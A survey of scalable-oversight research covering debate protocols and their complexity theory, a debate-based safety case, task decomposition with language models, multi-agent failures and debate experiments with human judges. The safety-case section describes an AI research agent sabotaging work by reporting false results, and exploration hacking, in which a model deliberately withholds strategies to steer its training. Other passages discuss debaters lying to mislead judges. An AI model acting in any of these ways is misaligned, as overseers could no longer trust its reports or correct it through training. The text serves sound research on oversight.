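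Irving and others had already noticed that the best move in a debate might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then showed with examples that people could often create this situation in ordinary language. They did not measure how often judges were misled, so their report does not establish how common the strategy would be among trained AI systems.

### The assumption about computing power

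The original PSPACE theorem and its extension with cross-examination both assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. An unlimited Bob would factor RSA-2048 and point to the false range. Nobody expected real debaters to be unlimited, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's own concepts would let it find flaws in arguments far too large to write out.

They came to think this was too optimistic. They concluded that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computations, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA. MA, named after Merlin and Arthur, contains the problems for which Merlin can write a polynomial-length proof that Arthur can check with the help of coin tosses. Debate might still help people verify arguments too long for them to check alone, but it would lose the exponential advantage that had made the theorem attractive.

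Amplification has the same weakness. If a person divides the question about RSA-2048 into 100 ranges, an assistant that answers "no factor here" every time will be right for 99 of them, but the combined answer will be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano identified two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust. One is small enough for a random search to find even a single flaw, and the other is robust enough that its conclusion is correct unless the argument has many flaws. The protocols of the next six years relied on either full written arguments or robustness.

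### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided obfuscation by making the debater write out the whole argument. They called their model doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge, but the dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power.

They represented human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The theorem IP = PSPACE can fail when a computation consults an oracle, which nobody can translate into polynomials. Competing debaters can still help, because they only have to find a disputed step and let the judge ask the oracle about it.

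In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the answers she expects people to give. Bob checks her work and names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. The theorem shows that for a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs at most roughly T log T steps, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is.

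This prevents Alice's trick with the ranges. To show that a range contains no factor, she would have to write out a check of every candidate in it, and there are far too many. The honest debater only has to write out the fast test and the proof that it works. If Alice does write out a false argument in full, Bob can find the error by going through it once.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues used contracts as their main example, noting that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. The method suits the baker's eighty-page lease well because one debater can explain every clause, the other can read all the explanations, and a person has to examine only the disputed passage.

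#### Adding chance

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also considered an oracle that answers yes with some probability. Suppose an AI system is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and must exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice estimates a 75 per cent chance that a person would find such a flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the researchers ask many people whether they see one, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 75 per cent.

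The computation must then continue with a particular answer, which neither debater should be able to choose. The protocol uses cross-examination to select it at random. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 0.75, so the computation continues as if a person had found a flaw. The result is random as long as one copy is honest and the other does not know the honest copy's number.

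This also helps with a problem Irving and colleagues left open in 2018, in which Alice reports 20 heads as a typical series of coin tosses. Under the new rules, she no longer chooses the tosses.

Small errors in Alice's probabilities can still add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit, K, on the computation's sensitivity. If each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most one percentage point, the final answer's probability must change by less than K points. The number of human judgements grows with K², so a computation that is ten times as sensitive needs 100 times as many.

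The number of judgements is fixed but can be very large. With K = 1, the formula in the published protocol gives about 20 million samples for a single disputed step. A tighter analysis might reduce this number, but the theorem's main achievement is showing that the number does not grow with the length of the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a slightly different version of the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

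The main limitation is that a complete argument must exist and be short enough for the debaters to write out. They may be able to write one out for a lease, but perhaps not for a conclusion that depends on a vast number of possibilities. In such cases, it would be much more useful to examine only one path through the argument, which was the hope in 2018.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returned to that hope in 2025. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only has to assign each part a probability, not find the false one. Alice then chooses a part to debate and must say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

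In the RSA-2048 example, Bob says the number is certainly not prime and gives each range a 99 per cent chance of being free of factors. These estimates are consistent because he also says exactly one range contains a factor. Alice must find a mistake in his probabilities. If she picks a range at random and divides it into 100 smaller ones, Bob can give each of those a 99.99 per cent chance of being free of factors. Alice knows no more than he does about where the factor is, so on average she gains almost nothing by continuing.

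Each round includes a consistency check. A random draw from Bob's probabilities for the parts determines whether the larger claim comes out true. Under the rules, the judge compares the result with the probability Bob gave that claim earlier. Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of his error and loses points if she was wrong. Bob loses any points Alice gains. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement.

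#### Why the argument must be stable

A dishonest Bob could misuse his right to be uncertain. Suppose 40 of 60 studies support a drug, and Alice truthfully claims that most of them do. Bob says her claim has only a 10 per cent chance of being true. For his estimates for the individual studies to be consistent with this, he must be wrong about at least one study by 22.5 percentage points or more. Alice can expose him by choosing that study.

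The figure follows from how many errors would overturn the majority. Ten of the 40 supporting studies would have to be wrong, leaving 30 out of 60. If exactly ten were always wrong, chosen at random, each supporting study would have only a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would be overturned every time. The conclusion's chance of being wrong can therefore be at most four times the largest error probability among the studies. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, at least one study must have an error probability of at least 22.5 per cent.

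An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε in each part leads to an error probability of at most ρε in the conclusion. The example has ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be true has ρ = 100. Bob could then give a true conclusion a 10 per cent chance while being wrong by only 0.9 percentage points about each step, which would be very hard to expose.

The rewards also grow by a factor of ρ each round. In the example, Bob's error shrinks from 90 points to 22.5, but each point is worth four times as much in the next round, so he cannot avoid the penalty by splitting a large lie into many small ones.

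The theorem guarantees that an honest Alice can secure a minimum average score against any Bob if she can answer all the questions that arise and has a stable way to divide the claim. If she is dishonest, some Bob can keep her average score low with not much more computation than she uses, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable. An honest Alice who has only an unstable argument may fail to establish a true claim, because the protocol gives up some true answers to avoid accepting false ones.

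Bob may still need a lot of computation. His work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of parts into which Alice divides each claim. This factor is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten, so the theorem is practical only if Alice divides claims into a few parts at a time. The difference between honest and dishonest scores also shrinks with every round. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, it is on the order of 1/256.

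Two features make the result harder to apply. It holds on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on a particular one. His strategy also depends on Alice's, since the proof fixes her strategy first and then constructs a response to it. This construction needs the true answers, which nobody could obtain in practice, so although the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, training would still have to find him.

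An earlier preprint defined stability using the probability of one part given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 version uses each part's overall probability instead. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among its authors, found and fixed the error.

Requiring stability excludes some important arguments. The baker's lease is safe only if no clause contains a serious trap, so one mistake can reverse the conclusion. Mathematical proofs have the same structure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests checking the mathematical parts of an argument by computer and using debate for conclusions that draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A proof program alone can't check a lease, because someone must decide what its words mean. For the lease, writing out the whole argument is probably the better choice.

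### How much the judge has to read

Earlier theorems barely addressed how much of a debate the judge must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) defined debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no values, that a judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict. The definition does not limit how much the debaters write.

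Their method represents a computation as a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts the values or gives the number of a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number and the three values at the gate. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, the number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all.

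The same method works on the judge's task. Alice can write out how the judge would evaluate an ordinary debate, and Bob can challenge one step of that evaluation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the problems a judge can settle by reading O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice that depends only on the question's length. The judge therefore needs to read only O(log n) bits to settle any problem that the 2018 theorem covered.

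If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must inspect at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random and make mistakes up to a third of the time saves at most three bits. According to the paper, about 20 queries are enough for a million-bit question. That figure fits a checking circuit with about n gates. With n² gates, the method would still need only about 43 queries.

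These results, including the 23-bit count, measure how much a judge reads, not how difficult the judgement is. Unlike a logic gate, which can be checked with a fixed rule, a clause in a lease may require knowing a good deal about the rest of the lease. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether the count would stay this low with limited debaters or in debates between real language models.

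### The best possible protocol for a black-box judge

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol than prover–estimator debate for the same stable arguments. Alice divides her claim into parts and says whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a part at random and the debate continues there, until a person judges the last claim.

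Suppose Alice says that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug, when no majority does. At least ten of those 40 claims must be false, because with fewer false claims she would still have a majority. Bob doesn't need to know which ones are false. If he picks one of the 40 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of choosing a false claim.

If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 studies support the drug, a single false claim could reverse the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The sensitivity is 50, so under a limit of 4 Alice loses immediately. She also loses with her 100 ranges, and she would lose with an honest argument that has 100 steps that must all be true. The protocol rejects both of these cases, which Barnes and Christiano found so similar, without distinguishing between them.

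Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity, an existing concept from complexity theory that is equivalent to the corrected definition of stability. It is defined by an optimisation problem whose solution also determines how often Bob picks each part, so he checks the more influential parts more often.

With sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, Bob exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to reject her claim. About 190 debates, each needing one human judgement, give a 95 per cent chance of catching a lie. If every claim had 60 parts, checking all the final claims instead would take 216,000 judgements.

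The guarantee applies to each question, not just on average. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning each debater does best by following the honest rules whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier than in prover–estimator debate, where the right strategy for Bob depends on Alice.

They also proved that no other protocol can do much better if it can only ask a black-box judge separate questions. In the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, any method that is right at least 95 per cent of the time needs at least 58 human judgements. They call their protocol instance-optimal because, for each argument, the number of judgements it needs is within a modest factor of the minimum. Better rules alone cannot remove the need for extra judgements when an argument is sensitive. Researchers would have to find a more robust argument or learn something about how the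 judge reaches a decision.

#### Whether debate still needs two debaters

Under these rules Bob samples at random and does not search for lies, so the judge may not need him. Chen, Kalai and Xi published protocols with a single prover in *How to Avoid Debate* (July 2026). They objected that debate depends on two models having equal abilities and on one of them being truthful, and that developers can't take either for granted.

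A single prover cannot work for every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore considered robust computations, whose results stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers is wrong. The prover lists the answers it says people would give, and the judge checks a random sample. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the prover must first send short checksums of its lists so that it cannot change them after learning which answers the judge will check.

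Their second method works without robustness if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, because the judge then needs to ask it only one question. Databases can be put into this form, but there is no reason to think human judgement can. Li and colleagues thought that adapting such methods to people would essentially require reading the code behind their judgement.

The assumption that protects debate from obfuscated arguments also weakens the case for having an opponent. Debate still has an advantage when the argument develops during the debate, because the single-prover method needs a fixed description of the whole computation at the start. Doubly-efficient debate also needs an opponent to find false clauses, since a single one can decide the answer.

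### What a safety case would still need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to establish, beyond a theorem about the protocol, to show that a trained AI system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises those written for AI alignment for departing from established practice.

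Buhl and colleagues imagined an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, doing what would take humans one or two weeks, and the company resets the data centre after each session. Debate training is supposed to make the agent honest in all but a small fraction of cases. Their argument has four main claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, playing well means being mostly correct, the agent's error rate will stay low during use, and the remaining errors are tolerable in this setting.

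| What the developer must show | Support that Buhl and colleagues proposed |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the game well | A mathematical proof |
| Training has reached that level of play | Signs that training has levelled off, and guarantees that the agent has not avoided better strategies |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A mathematical proof |
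| Small errors would not change those answers | None yet |
| People judge the smallest claims without large systematic errors | Trial debates, including some on questions with known answers |
| The model that stands in for human judges imitates them accurately | Tests of whether it is capable of deliberate deception |
| The error rate will not rise during use | Continued debate training |
| A few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Isolation of the agent and regular resets |

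Proofs can therefore support only part of the case. One of the largest gaps is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a successful strategy so that training will not reinforce it. If a debater never used a certain kind of good counterargument, its training scores would level off before it had learned to debate well. Buhl and colleagues suggested several ways to detect this, such as training one debater further while keeping the other fixed, but did not know how to get a reliable guarantee.

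Even examining every argument completely might not lead to the truth. A researcher's sense of which experiment is promising may come from experience that no series of steps can capture. A word might also have different definitions in two parts of an argument, as in the iceberg debates of 2019, and judges who see only the smallest claims would not notice. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover–estimator debate does not include it. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch.

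### The judge inside the proofs

The proof analogy has been more productive since 2020 than the original theorem alone might suggest. It let researchers identify unlimited computing power as the assumption that failed and replace it with exact conditions. They can now say how much work an honest debater must do, how sensitive an argument may be, and how many judgements it requires. Designers can also use the lower bound to tell when they should stop looking for better rules and change one of the assumptions instead.

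These protocols do not make human judgement more accurate. In these models, the oracle's answers determine what counts as correct. The 2023 protocol allows people to disagree, but an honest debater must predict how they will vote. If three-quarters of them misread the definition on page 6 of the lease, the debater who predicts 75 per cent wins, and the baker may still have to pay for the roof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what debate could achieve if the oracle gave wrong answers to some questions.

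To reduce human error, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this does not help when most people make the same mistake. Buhl and colleagues thought getting good human judgements would be among the hardest parts of the whole case.

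## Dividing work among language models, 2021–2026

Ought's trials with people were slow partly because every subquestion needed a person to answer it. Language models soon became good enough to answer the subquestions instead, so researchers could run divided tasks thousands or millions of times. Their experiments bear on both capability (whether a group of models can do what one model cannot) and checkability (whether people can verify divided work more easily). If only capability improved, supervisors would have more work that they cannot judge.

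### Books summarised in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The books averaged more than 100,000 words, but GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then combined 10 to 13 summaries at a time into one covering more of the book, and repeated this until a single summary remained, usually after four rounds. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, as far as they would fit, so that it could follow the story.

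People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two that the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour. Together, these took over 50 times as long as one of the small tasks.

In the final test, people read 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15 per cent scored 5. Some human summaries also scored 5 or 6, but human summaries were much better on average.

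Whole-book summaries also scored lower than those at any single step, because mistakes at each level carried into the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Other information disappeared because it never seemed important enough to pass on. Small signs of resentment may be too minor for any chapter summary and still add up to the theme of a novel. The definition on page 6 of the baker's lease could be lost the same way, since it looks routine to anyone who has not read page 61.

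The tree of summaries made some errors easier to find, because a reader could trace an isolated claim back to its passage. But a rater who saw only the lower summaries could not tell when they were wrong, and so might give a high rating to an accurate summary of a mistaken one. Wu and colleagues wanted raters to consult the original text, but this would have complicated the task, and GPT-3 could not have processed that much text.

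Dividing the work let GPT-3 process novels that were too long for it to read at once. Many later models can read a whole novel at once and no longer need the text divided for that purpose, but the people who supervise them still do not have 12 hours to read each book.

### Separate answers and stated reasoning

A model's explanation helps a person check its answer only if the model relied on that explanation to reach the answer. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, a method called chain of thought, but may give the same answer even after someone inserts a mistake into the reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether dividing the question makes the stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to what determined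 the answer.

One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The model asked when each band formed, and separate copies answered 1996 and 2004 without seeing the full question. The model then used both dates to answer the original question. The researchers compared this method with chain of thought and with a version in which one copy wrote and answered all the subquestions. They used 1,200 multiple-choice questions and a model built on the same base model as Claude 1.3.

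| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions answered by one copy | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Subquestions answered by separate copies | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate copies of the model resisted the user's suggestion best because most of them never saw it. Only the copies that divided the question and combined the answers saw the suggestion. Questioning witnesses separately has a similar benefit, though it is meant to expose lies rather than keep out bias.

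Answering subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with chain of thought. A model that saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning was right 79.7 per cent of the time, so answering separately gave only about a third of the improvement that chain of thought did. Some subquestions also made no sense without the original question, and Ought's workers had similarly struggled with missing context.

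These results suggest that dividing work makes a model's answers easier to check but doesn't make the model more capable, though they come from one model and four sets of fairly short questions. If a mistake in the stated reasoning changes the model's answer, the model used that reasoning, but the reasoning may still have been wrong to begin with. A model that relies more on its subanswers is also more likely to answer incorrectly when one of them is wrong.

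Ought pursued both aims in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which applied language models to questions about science. A developer starts with a simple procedure and compares its results with answers of known quality. The developer then uses a display of the individual steps to find the one that failed, divides or rewrites it, and tries again. Most of the divisions improved performance by helping the model use long texts. Even with the display, the developer needs good reference answers to know that something has gone wrong, and such answers may not exist for the questions that scalable oversight is meant to address.

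### A million steps without a mistake

Dividing a task creates more places where it can go wrong. Suppose a model must get all 1,000 steps of a task right, and gets each one right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and over a million steps the chance is practically zero.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, overcame this by repeating each step and taking a vote. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

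In the new system, each call to a model produced one move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

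For a model that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a small lead makes an enormous difference:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Chance of 1,048,575 correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 2 | About 1 in a million | 99.9% | 35% |
| 3 | About 1 in a billion | More than 99.99% | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. It completed the puzzle without an error, using more than three million calls. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) also uses redundancy and consensus, instead of better individual agents, to improve reliability.

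Voting works only if the voters make different mistakes. Suppose that in one unusual position the model chooses the same wrong move 60 per cent of the time. If a move must lead by three votes to win, the wrong move wins 77 per cent of the time. If it must lead by ten, the wrong move wins 98 per cent of the time.

In a preliminary test of 10,000 steps, run twice, no step went wrong both times. The full puzzle contained a few harder positions, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers found that very long or badly formatted responses were often a sign of confusion, and that discarding them reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. This filter worked for a puzzle with uniform steps, but a model can also misread a lease in a short, neatly formatted answer.

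The experiment shows that dividing a task can greatly increase what models can do when somebody already knows how to divide it. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so the models only had to follow it. The researchers acknowledged this and reported promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where models also chose the subtasks.

They argued that small steps would be easier to audit and would give agents fewer chances to collude, but they did not test either claim. Anyone can check a single move in the puzzle, but checking them all at ten seconds each would take a person about 2,900 hours. A program could do it at once because the rules are exact, but nobody has such a program for most of the judgements in a lease.

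### One agent or several

A team that uses more computing power than a single agent may do better for that reason alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, therefore gave teams and single agents similar total amounts of computing power and the same tools and instructions. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator that assigned and reviewed the work, some had agents that talked directly to one another, and some had both. In the simplest teams, the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers.

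| Task | Best team compared with one agent | Worst team compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

These are relative changes. In financial analysis, the average success rate rose from 34.9 per cent for one agent to 63.1 per cent for a team with a coordinator. In Minecraft, it fell from 56.8 per cent for one agent to 17.0 per cent for several agents working without communicating.

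Financial analysis suits a team because different agents can search news reports and company filings at the same time. In Minecraft, by contrast, making an object takes a series of moves, each of which changes what the next should be. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and made a wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the materials and a third to make the wall, although every agent could already see the materials and looking up the recipe took only one step. The messages between the agents used up effort they needed for the task.

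Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That may make teams less useful as models improve, but the researchers' statistical model explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance on data it had not seen. It was better at predicting which arrangement would do best, and was right in 87 per cent of new cases.

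In the paper, teams of agents failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Teams whose agents worked alone "amplified" errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator. These more alarming figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused.

The equal budgets make this a fair test of efficiency, but HCH assumes nearly unlimited labour, so a team that wastes effort could still succeed there. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use as more agents developed applications together. Tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination began to dominate. This result does not measure how good the applications were. Neither study examined whether people could check a team's work more easily than a single agent's.

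### Why teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks and found that the gains over single agents were often minimal. They identified 14 kinds of failure from the systems' records. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, about 42 per cent of the failures came from system design, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37 per cent came from poor coordination, such as when one agent did not pass on information or two made conflicting assumptions. In most of the rest, the agents stopped too early or did not check the result properly.

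These agents had no careers or departments to protect, so their failures support Wentworth's view that shared aims are not enough to make an organisation work. But Cemri's team studied models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer models have far surpassed, so the failure rates of 41 to 87 per cent that Meiklejohn (2026) quotes from the study in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* may be out of date. Amplification would also train its copies on the divided task, whereas adjusting the instructions was not enough to fix these teams.

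The study also offers modest evidence that people can check the agents' work. Experts who read the agents' records largely agreed about what had gone wrong, scoring 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But diagnosing faults in a test is easier than deciding whether to trust an answer that nobody can confirm.

Letting agents share what they know can create new errors. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,211 failed discussions between agents on subjects including medicine, finance and programming. Many failures began when agents first saw one another's answers. Some teams agreed too early or dropped a correct answer that only a minority had given. Because the sample contained only failures, it cannot show how often discussion does more harm than good.

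In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the voters never saw one another's answers, which helped keep their errors independent. This was possible because each voter had all the information it needed to choose the next move. But the copy that reads page 61 of the lease also needs information from page 6. If it receives another copy's mistaken interpretation of page 6 instead of the text itself, the two copies may agree without giving the baker any more reason to believe them.

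## Debate tested on judges who lack the answer, 2022–2026

An experiment on debate needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone but whose answers the researchers know. Several groups took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the standard test, only the debaters read the story. The judge sees the question and two possible answers, reads the debaters' arguments, and picks an answer.

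This is the same information asymmetry as in the 2018 MNIST experiment. The debaters may quote short passages, and software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the story word for word, so a debater can choose misleading quotations but cannot pass off an invented one. Because the stories are fiction, judges can rarely work out the answer from general knowledge.

Researchers call the general approach sandwiching. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains that they test whether a method can help a non-expert perform as well as an expert, here someone who has read the story. If it can, it might also help experts supervise systems that know more than they do.

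### What a gain is measured against

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little until someone compares it with the accuracy of a judge who had different help.

| Comparison | What the judge has | What it means if debate does better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and the two answers | The debate conveyed useful information |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser, who must defend the wrong answer half the time | An opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be lying |
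| Open consultancy | One adviser, who defends the answer it thinks is right | An opponent helps even when nobody has told the adviser to mislead |
| Judge with the text | The whole story | Debate is better than reading the story, which would be surprising |

Suppose an adviser knows the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the judge believes whatever it says. The judge will be right half the time in assigned consultancy and 90 per cent of the time in open consultancy. A debate that produced 80 per cent accuracy would look 30 percentage points better than assigned consultancy and 10 points worse than open consultancy.

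Researchers introduced assigned consultancy in 2023 as a comparison that would represent the worst case of training on human approval, in which a system learns to sound right whether or not it is. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use of AI has the same structure, since a person usually has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. But assigned consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, unlike everyday models, so a developer cannot use a gain over assigned consultancy to predict how much an opponent would help in practice.

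### Short exchanges with the story in view

The first two studies found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers, using up to three quotations in each argument. The 194 online workers who judged the answers could look at the story for only 90 seconds, while judges in the standard test could not see it.

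Some workers saw only the story, some also saw the quotations for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. In about half of the questions, the wrong answer had misled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the most plausible wrong option. On those questions, the quotations raised accuracy from 68.0 to 73.3 per cent, but adding the arguments did not raise it further (71.7 per cent). Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they had come to ignore the arguments because they did not trust them.

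The writers had worked separately, so they did not respond to each other's arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), a follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw quotations but no arguments were right 74.8 per cent of the time, wrong 17.5 per cent of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. When the scoring gave judges a stronger reason to abstain, they were right 66.7 per cent of the time and wrong 13.7 per cent without arguments, and right 64.7 per cent and wrong 13.3 per cent with them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

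Both studies were demanding tests of the arguments, which had to be useful beyond the evidence they cited because the judges in the comparison groups already had the best quotations and could look them up in context.

### Skilled human debaters

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the whole story from the judge and let the argument continue for as long as the judge wanted. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. After each round the judge stated how likely each answer was, could ask questions, and then either stopped or took a small penalty to hear more. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. A consultant got twice as much space, so that the judge would see as much text per round as in a debate.

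| Format | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Human debate's ten-point advantage over human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but its size is uncertain. Treating the sessions as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0 to 21 points. The researchers added consultancy only in June, four months after they began collecting debates, and the mix of participants changed over that time. They estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5 per cent accuracy, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers.

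Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage. In a debate, the opponent could quote that passage. Debaters also needed less evidence, revealing an average of 3.5 per cent of the story, compared with 5.8 per cent for consultants. Michael and colleagues suggested that debaters need to quote less because a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent cannot refute it.

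Debate did not make judges more accurate when GPT-4 did the arguing, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When it argued alone as a consultant, judges were right 87 per cent of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74 per cent if it defended the right one. Since judges already spotted most of its lies, an opponent had little to add. As a debater, GPT-4 also often wasted its quotations, and 35 per cent of the text it quoted had already appeared in the debate.

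Michael and colleagues also compared debate with court trials, and considered whether an AI system could instead act as a neutral investigator, as in an inquisitorial trial. Developers would first need a way to make the investigator seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve. AI debate can also avoid the differences in lawyers' skill that distort real trials, because the same model can argue both sides.

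### Persuasive models

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, obtained the gain with language models as debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates and consultancies each lasted three rounds, with a total limit of 900 words. For human judges, the researchers chose 21 paid annotators based on the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another.

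| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | Probably at least 89% |

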